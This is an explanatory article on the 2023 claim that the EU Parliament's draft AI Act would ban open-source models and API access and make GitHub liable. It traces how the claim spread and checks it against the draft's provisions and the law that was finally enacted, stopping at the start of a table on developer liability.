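# The 2023 claim that the EU AI Act would ban open-source AI and make GitHub liable

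## The May 2023 post and the draft law it described

On 13 May 2023 the website Technomancers.ai published a post titled "EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software". Its author, who signed as "Delos Prime", wrote that a draft European law would ban OpenAI, Google and other large American firms from offering API access to their generative AI models, which lets people use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. The author added that the draft would punish American open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use and modify, if unlicensed generative models became available in Europe. It would also punish GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, on the same grounds.

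The post described the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence. Two committees had approved this version two days earlier. It was a negotiating position, and the Act that resulted from the negotiations has been in force since August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

The post's text survives in copies. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted long excerpts, including the original opening paragraphs, in *AI #12*, an issue of a newsletter on AI. An anonymous blog repost, *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023), has a fuller list of provisions. It matches the excerpts almost word for word where the two overlap, except in the opening, which the reposter rewrote. In the original opening, the Act bans API access to the companies' generative models, while in the rewritten one it bans the models themselves. Mowshowitz is therefore the better source for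 the opening, and the repost for the list. The date comes from a forum thread, also headed *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023), and the byline from a link preview that Detlaf (2023) posted later that month in *EU AI Act to Target US Open Source Software*.

### How the EU makes a regulation

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of an EU law, and no other body can do so, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Institutional Context*. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, then each examine the proposal and may amend it. It becomes law only if Parliament and Council agree on the same text, according to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*. They usually reach agreement through trilogues, which are negotiations among representatives of all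 three institutions. Each side settles its own position before the talks begin.

By the summer of 2023 there were three versions of the AI Act: the Commission's proposal of April 2021, the Council's position of December 2022 and Parliament's amendments. Parliament's draft exists in two forms. Its Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees adopted the first on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* counts 771 amendments in that text. The full Parliament adopted a revised form on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent the file back to the committees for negotiations with the other institutions. The post dealt with the May text. Some provisions were numbered differently in the June text, so commentary from the two months can use different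 labels for the same provision.

Data Protection Report's *The AI Act* (2023), a law-firm note on the committee vote that May, predicted that some of the amendments would most likely not survive the trilogue. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) described the rules for foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, as perhaps the biggest departure from the Commission and Council drafts. Those rules also alarmed Delos Prime the most, and they still needed the agreement of the Council, whose own draft did not contain them.

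The main dates come from EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the official record of the file, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) and the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its negotiating position |
| 11 May 2023 | Two Parliament committees adopt their amendments |
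| 13 May 2023 | Technomancers.ai publishes the post |
| 14 June 2023 | The full Parliament adopts a revised set of amendments |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The Act's obligations did not all apply when it entered into force. The law firm Slaughter and May describes obligations that phase in from 2025 to 2030, with the enforcement framework active since 2 August 2026. On 16 June 2026 Parliament also voted for changes to the Act under a simplification package known as the AI Omnibus, in wording the institutions had already agreed, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

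### How the AI Act works

Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the Act's core comes from Europe's product safety regime, which they describe as unfamiliar to many in the United States. Under this regime, which also covers toys and machinery, the law sets requirements, someone checks the product against them, and the supplier may then sell it across the EU. Readers who expect a licensing statute or a code of liability for software can easily misread the Act.

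Most duties start when someone places a product on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Who owes the duties depends on the role a person plays:

- A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. It makes no difference whether they charge for it.
- A deployer uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's proposal had called this person a "user".
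- An importer is a person established in the EU who first places a non-EU supplier's product on the EU market.

Parliament changed the word "user" but kept the Commission's definitions of provider and importer. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the institutions' versions side by side.

The strictness of the Act's rules depends mostly on what a system is for. The Act prohibits a few practices outright, such as social scoring, which classifies people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. The heaviest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, which either serve one of a list of sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or act as a safety component of a product. In the Parliament draft, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements, and then bear the CE mark familiar from electrical goods. Its provider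 must also enter it in an EU database. Some other systems, such as chatbots, have transparency duties, and most of the rest face few obligations or none.

The committees changed which systems fell into these classes in May 2023. They added bans, including ones on predictive policing and real-time biometric identification in public spaces, and put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list.

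Foundation models fit this scheme badly because they have no single purpose to classify. The June text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Parliament added a new Article 28b, which gave providers of these models their own list of duties. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* notes that the article also covered models under open-source licences, and attributes its addition to the release of GPT-4, Microsoft's AI-powered Bing and Google's chatbot while Parliament was working on its compromises. The enacted Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead for the same kind of model.

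Two exemptions matter for open source and for GitHub. The open-source exemption, Article 2(5e) of the Parliament draft (5d in the May numbering), exempted AI components under free and open-source licences from the Act, with stated exceptions. Under the hosting exemption in general EU internet law, a service that stores other people's content is not liable for that content as long as it does not know of anything illegal and acts once it finds out.

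EU laws open with recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties by themselves. The duties are in the numbered articles and the annexes those articles refer to.

### What the post asserted

Delos Prime worked from a 144-page PDF of the amended Act, called it "a complicated pain to read", and gave page numbers for the provisions. The main assertions, with those pages, were these:

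1. API access is "essentially banned". A third party who uses an API and gets a model to do something new would have to get the new function certified. The model's original provider would have to hand over confidential technical information for that purpose (p. 37).
2. Models need a licence before release. Developers of "high-risk" projects and foundation models would have to register them with the government and disclose their expected functions, data sources, computing resources, benchmark results and red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave (pp. 23–29). They would also face expensive third-party tests, against benchmarks that nobody had yet created (pp. 14–15). Deployers would go through a permitting review of their own, with an exemption for small businesses in the EU (p. 26).
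3. Open-source foundation models are not exempt, and their programmers and distributors carry legal liability. For other open-source AI, liability shifts to whoever uses the software or brings it to market (p. 70).
4. GitHub would be liable for hosting an unlicensed model. So would an American developer who put a model on GitHub, or code that uses an API, once it became available in the EU (pp. 37 and 39–40). The opening paragraphs give the legal ground: hosting services would be liable "as importers".
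5. Fines reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The list of provisions gives a range of 2% to 4% for companies and adds that European small firms and startups "get a break" (p. 75).
6. The Act reaches worldwide. It covers providers and deployers in other countries where they intend the system's output for use in the EU (pp. 68–69).
7. Third parties can force fines. They could litigate through a country's AI regulator, challenge the same system in several member states, and compel a reluctant regulator to impose a penalty (p. 71).
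8. The draft defines risk very vaguely, with dangers to the environment, democracy and the rule of law on the list (p. 26).
9. LoRA is "essentially banned". LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to modify a large model by training a small add-on instead of the whole. An open-source project would need a new certificate every time it extended its model in this way (p. 14).

The author used "licensing", "certification", "registration" and "permitting" interchangeably. The author's confidence also varied. The opening claimed that the draft "expressly forbids safe-harbor provisions for open source generative systems". Later, in the passage on developers' liability, the author complained that the Act was poorly worded and wrote that it "seems to mean" that one may release traditional machine-learning models as open source but not generative ones.

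The post predicted that these provisions would make API access so complicated that companies would offer it only to large business customers, and programmers at home would lose the cheap access then available. It also predicted that American companies imposing such limits in the United States would come into conflict with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law there. GitHub, it suggested, might find Europe too difficult to deal with and cut it off. Delos Prime wrote "if enacted", presenting the text as a bill, but expected it to pass and gave little sense of how much bargaining lay ahead.

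Many readers came across the post through Mowshowitz's newsletter, where the excerpts run straight into Mowshowitz's own interpretation. Mowshowitz wrote that the EU was proposing to "essentially ban open source models outright", to ban API access, and to ban LoRAs "or any other way of 'modifying' an AI system". The LoRA claim appears under its own heading in the repost, but the newsletter's excerpts omit that passage, which makes the claim look like Mowshowitz's addition. The outright ban on open-source models is Mowshowitz's wording; Delos Prime had written that open-source foundation models were not exempt and that releasing one without a licence would make the developer liable.

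## How the claim spread and who disputed it

People who read the post in May 2023 had some reason to believe it, because researchers and software companies had been warning since the previous summer that the AI Act could burden open-source developers. The post spread through forums, newsletters, a podcast and a mailing list in about two weeks, and hardly anyone who repeated it seemed to have checked it against the draft Act. Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, did so within four days and rejected the main claims.

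### The earlier warnings

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published one of the first warnings on 24 August 2022. TechCrunch reported on it in September, and the technology forum Slashdot shared that report in *The EU's AI Act Could Have a Chilling Effect On Open Source*. The report quotes Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that a single student developing an AI capability could not afford to comply with EU rules and might have to keep the software private. He wanted the EU to regulate applications instead, such as autonomous vehicles and toys.

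The worry soon reached a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. Eight months before the post, Milton Ponson wrote in a message to the list that the Act "could spell disaster for open source development" and leave AI to large companies, citing a news item in The Register. Berezovskyi (2022) quoted the message in a reply.

GitHub has spoken for open-source developers in EU deliberations since the Commission introduced the Act in 2021, according to its *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023). Its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, went to Brussels in February 2023 and asked policymakers to exempt those developers. "The U.S. and China don't have to win it all," he said, according to Slashdot's *GitHub CEO On Why Open Source Developers Should Be Exempt*. His request came three months before Delos Prime wrote that the Act would punish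 developers on GitHub.

That spring, founders of European AI companies also told the startup news site Sifted that the Act would put large language models under the heaviest scrutiny even when nobody used them for anything sensitive (*EU's new AI law could decimate generative AI on the continent*). In April RIPE NCC (2023), the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe, announced that it had written to members of the European Parliament because it was worried about how a different bill, the Cyber Resilience Act, would affect open-source software. Technical readers in Europe were therefore hearing the same complaint about two EU laws at once.

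The warnings about the AI Act concerned earlier drafts and dealt mainly with the cost and difficulty of compliance, which falls short of a ban. By May 2023, Parliament's committees had added the open-source exemption but excluded foundation models from it. I think someone who remembered the warnings and then heard about that exclusion would have readily believed the claim.

### Two weeks of repetition

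The post appeared on Saturday 13 May. A thread on the forum Scanalyst, *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software*, copied its opening and added commentary, but nobody in the thread looked at the draft Act. The member who started the thread argued that "generative" was so loosely defined that it could cover anything, and took the post's phrase about safe harbours, which are legal protections from liability, to mean clauses that programmers write into their own licences. Later replies dealt with motives, and one member wrote that European lawmakers wanted to stop open-source AI from helping populist movements.

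A repost on CounterSocial, a small social network, appears from its ID number to date from 15 May. The repost, *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software*, includes the two sentences about banning API access and sanctioning GitHub. It leaves out the next sentence, in which Delos Prime mentioned open-source exceptions for traditional machine learning, so readers could not tell from it that the draft had any. It appeared beside a link to an open letter in which LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI, asked Parliament to protect open-source AI. The only reply was about another item, a remark by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that companies should set the rules for AI.

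The claim reached a newsletter on Tuesday 16 May. In The Neuron's *Brutal AI regulations*, the writers told subscribers that they had spent Monday night "dissecting" the 144-page amendment. They did not mention the post, but what they reported follows it closely:

- The draft would ban anyone from making AI models accessible in Europe without "licensing". (The summary at the top of the issue drops the condition and has the EU proposing to ban API access.)
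- High-risk projects would have to disclose their data sources, functionality and red teaming.
- Fines would reach $21.8 million, which is the post's €20 million in dollars, or 4% of revenue.
- Developers could be liable "for releasing an unlicensed model" if a community project became available in Europe. Delos Prime had used the same five words.

The draft's text makes it doubtful that The Neuron's writers worked from it. An undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high-risk foundation models*, reproduces Article 28b, which lists the duties of foundation model providers, along with the fines. The article requires providers to register a model, and the only licences it mentions are free and open-source ones. The fine for breaching it was up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, half of what the newsletter reported. The writers usefully cautioned that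 the bill's passage was not "a given", and they left out the claims about LoRA and lawsuits by third parties.

Christopher Detzel and Michael Burke discussed "an article" on the subject in an undated podcast episode. Burke repeated the claims about API access, open-source models, LoRA and fines, but went further than the post on developers' liability. Delos Prime had written that a developer would be liable for releasing an unlicensed model, while Burke told listeners that a developer could be responsible if somebody else misused the model. Burke compared this to blaming someone who wrote a paper about jumping off a bridge when a reader jumps.

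Mowshowitz discussed the post in *AI #12* later in the week of 16 May. The newsletter links to the full PDF of the draft, but Mowshowitz relied on Delos Prime's excerpts and quoted no other part of the law. Mowshowitz concluded that the EU was proposing to "essentially ban open source models outright", and wrote in the issue's introduction that the draft would ban them "de facto".

Mowshowitz's other additions were mostly predictions. Mowshowitz thought the liabilities were so broad that no big company's lawyers would ever approve a model as capable as GPT-4. Mowshowitz also predicted that GitHub would lose users if it removed everything that broke the Act, that the EU would sue GitHub even if it blocked European visitors, and that the internet might have to split into an American and a European one.

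The claim convinced Mowshowitz even though he was critical of open-source AI and would have welcomed some limits on open models. In the same issue, he accused Meta of trying to "destroy the world via open source AI". He wanted regulation to address the danger of AI killing everyone, and objected that the European draft would do great economic damage while hardly addressing that danger.

The newsletter also quotes some of the reaction on Twitter. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote of "unbelievably stupid draft regulations" and said that a European founder planning an AI startup might do well to move elsewhere, and that Britain could become a haven from EU rules. Nothing shows that Graham was answering the post. He mentioned neither the post nor any provision of the draft, and Mowshowitz prints the remark after the excerpts without explaining what prompted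 it. Graham could as easily have been reacting to press coverage or to the draft itself.

After Graham's remark, the newsletter includes an exchange about who was to blame, in which neither person asked whether the regulations were as stupid as Graham thought. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, blamed the people in technology who kept talking about the end of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, replied that EU regulators had not particularly discussed that risk.

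On 19 May the post reached the mailing list of RIPE, a community of European network operators. Two days earlier Daniel Karrenberg had asked members for reading material ahead of an evening discussion on AI. Lennox (2023), in *BoF on Tuesday Evening*, replied with a link to the post and quoted its first paragraph without comment. Unlike the CounterSocial repost, Lennox's excerpt included the sentence about exceptions for traditional machine learning. The next message in the thread, from Abley (2023), recommended an article about the "basic fallacy" behind the panic over AI and did not address the claim.

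Detlaf was still sharing the link on 26 May, nine days after Bjarnason had published a rebuttal.

### The people who disputed it

Some readers were suspicious but could not settle the matter. In a small forum exchange, *Open source and EU*, one participant guessed that the Technomancers author was "probably pretty anti-regulation" and doubted that generative AI was open in any useful sense, given how much money it takes to build. The participant admitted to being confused about whether the proposed rules were reasonable.

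Bjarnason's essay of 17 May, *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models*, goes through the amended text that Parliament had published, quoting articles and giving page numbers. Bjarnason writes about the web and digital publishing and says he is not a lawyer.

In his essay, Bjarnason refers to a blog post "later popularised by a noted tech commentator" but names neither the post nor the commentator. He lists four claims and strikes them all out: that the EU is banning open-source models, that hosting AI models or code will be illegal, that the EU is banning access through an API, and that it is banning fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. These claims leave little doubt that he meant the Technomancers post or something derived from it.

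Some of the claims Bjarnason rebutted are blunter than those in Delos Prime's post. The post said that open-source foundation models would need a licence and that GitHub would be liable for hosting unlicensed models, which is narrower than a ban on hosting. Bjarnason was answering the claim as it had spread on social media, so a reader who knows only the rebuttal will think the post was cruder than it was.

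He also wrote angrily, describing the AI industry as having a "temper tantrum" and blaming a panic in the American tech industry. That explanation is incomplete, because European founders had made their own complaints in the spring and European network operators were sharing the post.

Paul Keller of Open Future, a European digital policy organisation, published a careful analysis of the draft's effect on open-source AI before Bjarnason did. It appeared on 11 May, the day of the committee vote and two days before the post, so it cannot be a reply to the post and is useful as an independent check. Anyone who wanted a specialist's view that weekend could have found it.

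The post's claim came up again in June 2023, in a Hacker News thread about a Stanford study of how well foundation model makers met the draft Act's requirements. Commenters corrected the claim, and one, with the username heidekrueger, linked to notes on the post's errors.

GitHub kept working on the text of the law. In July it joined Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing AI models, and others in EleutherAI's position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. It argues that open access to models, datasets and software lets academics, regulators and the public examine what AI systems can do and where they fail. These organisations still wanted changes after both Parliament votes, so Bjarnason's description of the foundation model rules as "exciting, not scary" was not the general view among people who publish open models.

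### Whether ChatGPT caused the misreading

The subtitle of Bjarnason's essay warns against relying on "ChatGPT summaries for important texts", which implies that the alarm began with such a summary. Bjarnason is more tentative in the essay itself, writing "I'm guessing" and offering two possibilities, that the alarmed readers misinterpreted the draft or that ChatGPT misinterpreted it for them.

Bjarnason suspects that the mistake came from misreading Article 2 of the draft, which lists what the Act leaves alone. One paragraph preserves the existing rules on hosting. Another, the open-source exemption, ends with a sentence denying "this exemption" to foundation models. Readers may have applied that sentence to the whole list, so that foundation models seemed to lose the protection of the hosting rules too. The numbering probably added to the confusion, since two consecutive paragraphs in the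 May text are both 5d. His explanation fits the post's opening claim about safe harbours well, since anyone who misread the article this way would think the draft had taken them away from open-source models.

The evidence for ChatGPT's part in it is much weaker. The idea is plausible, since tools for questioning a long PDF through a chatbot existed and *AI #12* lists one, ChatPDF. But Delos Prime's page references lead to relevant parts of the document. The post cites pages 39–40 for the liability of developers and GitHub, and Bjarnason finds Article 28b on pages 39–41. The post also contains hurried typing errors, including a fine of "€20,000,0000" that appears both in Mowshowitz's excerpts and in the anonymous blog copy, *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software*. The errors suggest that a person typed at least that passage, but they don't show how that person had read the draft.

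People could also become alarmed without ChatGPT or Delos Prime's post. The Effective Altruism Forum essay does not cite Delos Prime, and its author, who disclaims any expertise in the legislation, had the full text of Article 28b but was nearly as worried. The essay quotes the article at length and concludes that the duties could apply even to small, older models such as GPT-J and T5. Its author also feared that fine-tuning an existing model might count as bringing a new one to market, and that people outside the EU who merely uploaded a free model would face legal uncertainty. The essay predicts that the draft would "kill European AI startups and open-source projects".

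## Whether the law would ban open-source models and API access

The Parliament draft contained no ban on open-source models or on API access. It did forbid putting a foundation model, open-source or not, on the EU market before the model met a list of requirements. How close this came to a ban depends on who had to meet the requirements and whether they could.

### The open-source exemption

The European Parliament attached exceptions to the open-source exemption in Article 2(5e). The Act still applied to an open-source component if a provider put it on the market as part of a high-risk system, a system for a prohibited practice, or a system with transparency duties, such as a chatbot or a deepfake generator. The last sentence of the article excluded foundation models from the exemption.

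Neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed an open-source exemption, according to Open Future. Parliament had, but Paul Keller, who wrote Open Future's analysis, doubted that it would have much effect. Most useful AI either is a foundation model or interacts directly with people, so he thought the exemption might cover only components that do nothing by themselves. Parliament's text was also stricter on people who publish foundation models than the Commission's original proposal, which had regulated models only if someone built them into a high-risk system, as a July 2023 position paper by EleutherAI and its partners notes.

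### The duties in Article 28b

Before making a foundation model available on the EU market or putting it into service, its provider had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, which included checking the sources for suitability and bias;
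- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
- follow standards for saving energy, once the EU had published them, and build the model so that its energy use could be measured and logged;
- write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years;
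- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. All of these duties applied equally to downloadable models and models available only through an API.

Keller counted six uses of "appropriate" in the article and considered the duties too vague for anyone to meaningfully comply with.

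### Registration and licensing

A licensing authority examines applications and can refuse them. Article 28b instead required providers to register by entering information in a database. Delos Prime's list of that information largely matched the list in the draft.

The post was wrong to call this a licence, because no authority had to approve the release of a foundation model. Providers had to ensure their own compliance. In recital 60h, the European Parliament acknowledged that methods for third-party audits of such models were still being developed. It expected developers to rely on internal assessments, with independent evaluators as one possible measure. The draft's closest equivalent to a licence was the certificate that certain high-risk systems needed from a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to check products.

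Still, the draft would have made it illegal to release a model that failed its requirements, and many existing models probably failed them. The law firm Fieldfisher wrote in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the May text had been in force. People who called the draft a ban could cite that assessment, although a provider could have returned a model to the market by fixing it.

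### APIs, new capabilities and fine-tuning

Most of the post's errors about APIs and fine-tuning come from applying the rules for high-risk systems to foundation models. Parliament distinguished the two, writing in recital 60g that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems".

Article 28 contained a rule similar to the certification rule that the post described for new uses of a model through an API, but with a condition that Delos Prime left out. Someone who substantially modified an AI system became its new provider only if the result was a high-risk system. The original provider then had to hand over technical documentation and give other reasonable help. A foundation model provider had the same duty when someone built its model directly into a high-risk system. Providers had to disclose trade secrets only under confidentiality measures agreed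 beforehand.

A company that used GPT-4 through an API to screen job applicants would be supplying a high-risk system, so it would need a conformity assessment and could ask OpenAI for information. A programmer who used the same model to suggest recipes would not need the assessment or the information.

The draft assumed that API access would continue. In recital 60f, Parliament asked companies that offered a foundation model through an API to cooperate with the businesses building on it for as long as the service ran. Companies could avoid this by handing over the model with full information about it, or by restricting the API so that those businesses could comply without help. The option to restrict the API lends some support to the post's prediction that companies would narrow access, but the draft did not require them to.

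The claim that every use of LoRA would need a new certificate fails for a similar reason. As Bjarnason pointed out, the draft defined a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider had not foreseen in its initial risk assessment. It also had to affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system had been assessed. Article 28b did not use the term. The "permitting review" that the post described for deployers was also a rule about high-risk systems. Deployers had to assess the effects on fundamental rights themselves and notify the national authority, but they did not need its permission.

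Bjarnason's account of fine-tuning was too reassuring, though. He wrote that someone who fine-tuned a foundation model for a specialised purpose would "probably be fine" as long as the original provider had complied. But the extra duties for generative AI also applied to "providers who specialise a foundation model into a generative AI system". A developer who used LoRA to turn an open model into a public chatbot could therefore have had to add safeguards against illegal output and provide a summary of copyrighted training data. A fine-tuned model that could still do a wide range of tasks might also have counted as a foundation model itself.

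He made a smaller mistake in the other direction, writing that providers would have to re-register a foundation model after every substantial modification. The draft only required them to keep the entry up to date.

### Whether publishing a model triggered the duties

Keller found a conflict in the draft that matters more for open source than any of the post's claims. Article 28b covered foundation models "provided under free and open source licences", and its duties began only when a provider made a model available on the market or put it into service. But in recital 12b, Parliament wrote that making open-source AI components available on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market. Keller concluded that developers who published a foundation model on an open repository could not tell whether they had to comply.

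On one reading, a free upload to a site like Hugging Face never triggered the duties, and the reference to open-source licences covered only commercial releases. Under the recital, a release might count as commercial if, for example, the provider charged for the component or for technical support, or ran a platform through which it earned money from other services.

Under the other reading, the recital protected only "AI components", and Parliament had just denied foundation models the exemption for components. The draft did not define a component, so its wording could not settle which reading was right. Because 12b was only a recital, a cautious lawyer would have advised a developer to prepare for the stricter reading. Depending on the reading, a volunteer group publishing a model had to meet either all of the obligations in Article 28b or none of them.

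The July 2023 position paper asked negotiators to state clearly that sharing components on public repositories does not bring developers under the Act. Its signatories were Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. They accepted that the duties on risk, data governance and documentation, and the extra duties for generative models, should apply to every foundation model on the market, including open ones. They argued that the remaining duties should apply only to models that were deployed commercially or exceeded some threshold.

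EleutherAI and the other signatories objected on practical grounds. They called a quality management system the biggest obstacle. Such a system normally needs a defined final product and staff who know the law, and volunteer projects usually have neither. Hiring independent experts costs money, and only the owner of a computing cluster can accurately measure the energy that training uses. It was also unclear who in a loose collaboration would keep records for ten years. EleutherAI itself was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

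Bjarnason thought most of the duties were "the sort of stuff you should be doing anyway", because companies selling large machine-learning systems to big customers had done similar things until recently. That argument is fair for OpenAI or Google, but less so for volunteers who have nothing to sell.

### Pythia as a test case

EleutherAI gave the most concrete example of what the draft might have prevented. In April 2023 it had released Pythia, a set of language models for researchers who study how a model's abilities develop during training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and EleutherAI trained each size on two datasets. For each model, it published 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training.

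EleutherAI said it could not repeat such a project under the Parliament text, because each of over 5,000 variations and checkpoints would count as a separate model and need its own documentation, testing and reporting. Sixteen models with 154 checkpoints each account for only 2,464, so the total must include other variations that EleutherAI did not list.

The draft allowed this reading but did not require it. It did not say that each checkpoint was a separate foundation model, but it also had no provision letting a provider cover a whole family of models with one set of documents. A checkpoint saved early in training, when a model can do very little, probably would not have met the definition of a foundation model. On the more generous reading of recital 12b, EleutherAI would have had no obligations for a free upload.

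EleutherAI also objected that it would have to report energy data that its cloud providers regard as proprietary. The draft was slightly milder than EleutherAI suggested. Article 28b required that a model's energy use could be measured and logged, but the list of information required for the database included computing power and training time, not energy. EleutherAI had good reason to worry, but its figure of 5,000 describes the worst case.

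### How existing models scored

The day after the full Parliament voted, researchers at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), a test of existing models against the draft. They identified 22 requirements for foundation model providers and scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each of 12 that they could check from public information, for a maximum total of 48. Two of the researchers scored every provider separately before the whole team settled the differences.

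The scores below come from Tech Brew (2023), The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act* and Axios's *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). The Stanford team divided the releases into open and closed.

| Model | Provider | Release | Score out of 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and the BigScience research project | Open | 36 |
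| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Open | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Closed | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | Open | 21 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 7 |

Aleph Alpha, a German company, came last with 5 points. No provider complied fully, but the two best scores went to open models, which is evidence against the idea that the draft singled out open source. Open models did well on disclosing their data and computing resources, where EleutherAI scored 19 out of 20. Closed models did better on the deployment requirements, where PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12, because a company that controls access to its model can monitor how people use it.

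Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. A provider that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on every requirement would have scored 42. But they left out some of the most substantive requirements, which they could not judge from outside, and warned that their scores therefore understate how hard full compliance would be. The study mostly measured what providers disclosed, so it doesn't refute the volunteers' complaint about quality management.

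### Rebuttals that went too far

In June 2023, some commenters rightly said that the post had confused high-risk systems with foundation models. One of them then wrongly claimed that all the regulation the post described concerned high-risk systems. The duties in Article 28b applied to every foundation model, whatever people used it for.

The draft set no minimum size or cost for foundation models, though another commenter thought that only very large models, costing at least tens of millions of dollars, would count and that ordinary open-source projects were safe. The definition of a foundation model gave no amount of data or money for "at scale". Parliament defined "large training runs" by a very high threshold of computing power but did not use the term in Article 28b. Recital 60g excluded only models built for a narrow set of applications. EleutherAI and its partners estimated that several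 hundred open models already met the definition.

### The rules that became law

The final negotiations had to reconcile Parliament's Article 28b with the Council's separate article on general-purpose AI. The result was much easier on most open-source developers. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) compared the enacted Act with Parliament's June 2023 draft. It found that the draft treated all providers equally, while the Act has stricter duties for the most powerful models and a partial exemption for open ones. Keller and the coalition had both asked for two levels of duties.

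Article 53 of the Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models four main duties. They must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt only from the first two, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*. The European Commission's *Recital 104* says the other two duties remain because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into a model or whether its developer respected copyright.

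The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. By default, a model is in this class if training it took at least 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models that, by outside estimates, met this threshold in August 2024, including Llama 3.1-405B, whose parameters Meta had published. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks, even if the models are open.

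In July 2025 the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how it interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). A provider that makes money from an open model cannot use the exemption, as CADE notes in *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

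The guidelines also cover fine-tuning. Someone who modifies a model may become a provider themselves, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. LoRA is designed to reduce the computing power that fine-tuning needs, so a hobbyist who adapts a large model with it will normally stay far below that threshold.

Pythia would probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models too. The guidelines treat 10^23 training operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, the model processes. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 2 × 10^22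 operations, about a fifth of the threshold.

The Act does not define "open source", so it remains uncertain which licences qualify, and the Commission has some freedom in deciding, as Orrick notes. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus changed parts of the Act that summer but did not remove Article 53, which was still in the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page as at 27 July 2026.

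Open models and API access remain available in the EU. The French company Mistral publishes models that anyone can download, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell API access to European customers.

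## Whether GitHub and US developers would be liable

The Parliament draft did not make GitHub liable for hosting a foundation model that failed the draft's requirements, but it could have made the model's American developer liable.

Suppose a hobbyist in Ohio uploads a free language model to GitHub under an open-source licence, and someone in Berlin downloads it. The table shows each party's role and duties under the June text, which the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's Official Journal, and under the Commission's definitions where Parliament kept them.

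| Person | Role under the draft | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
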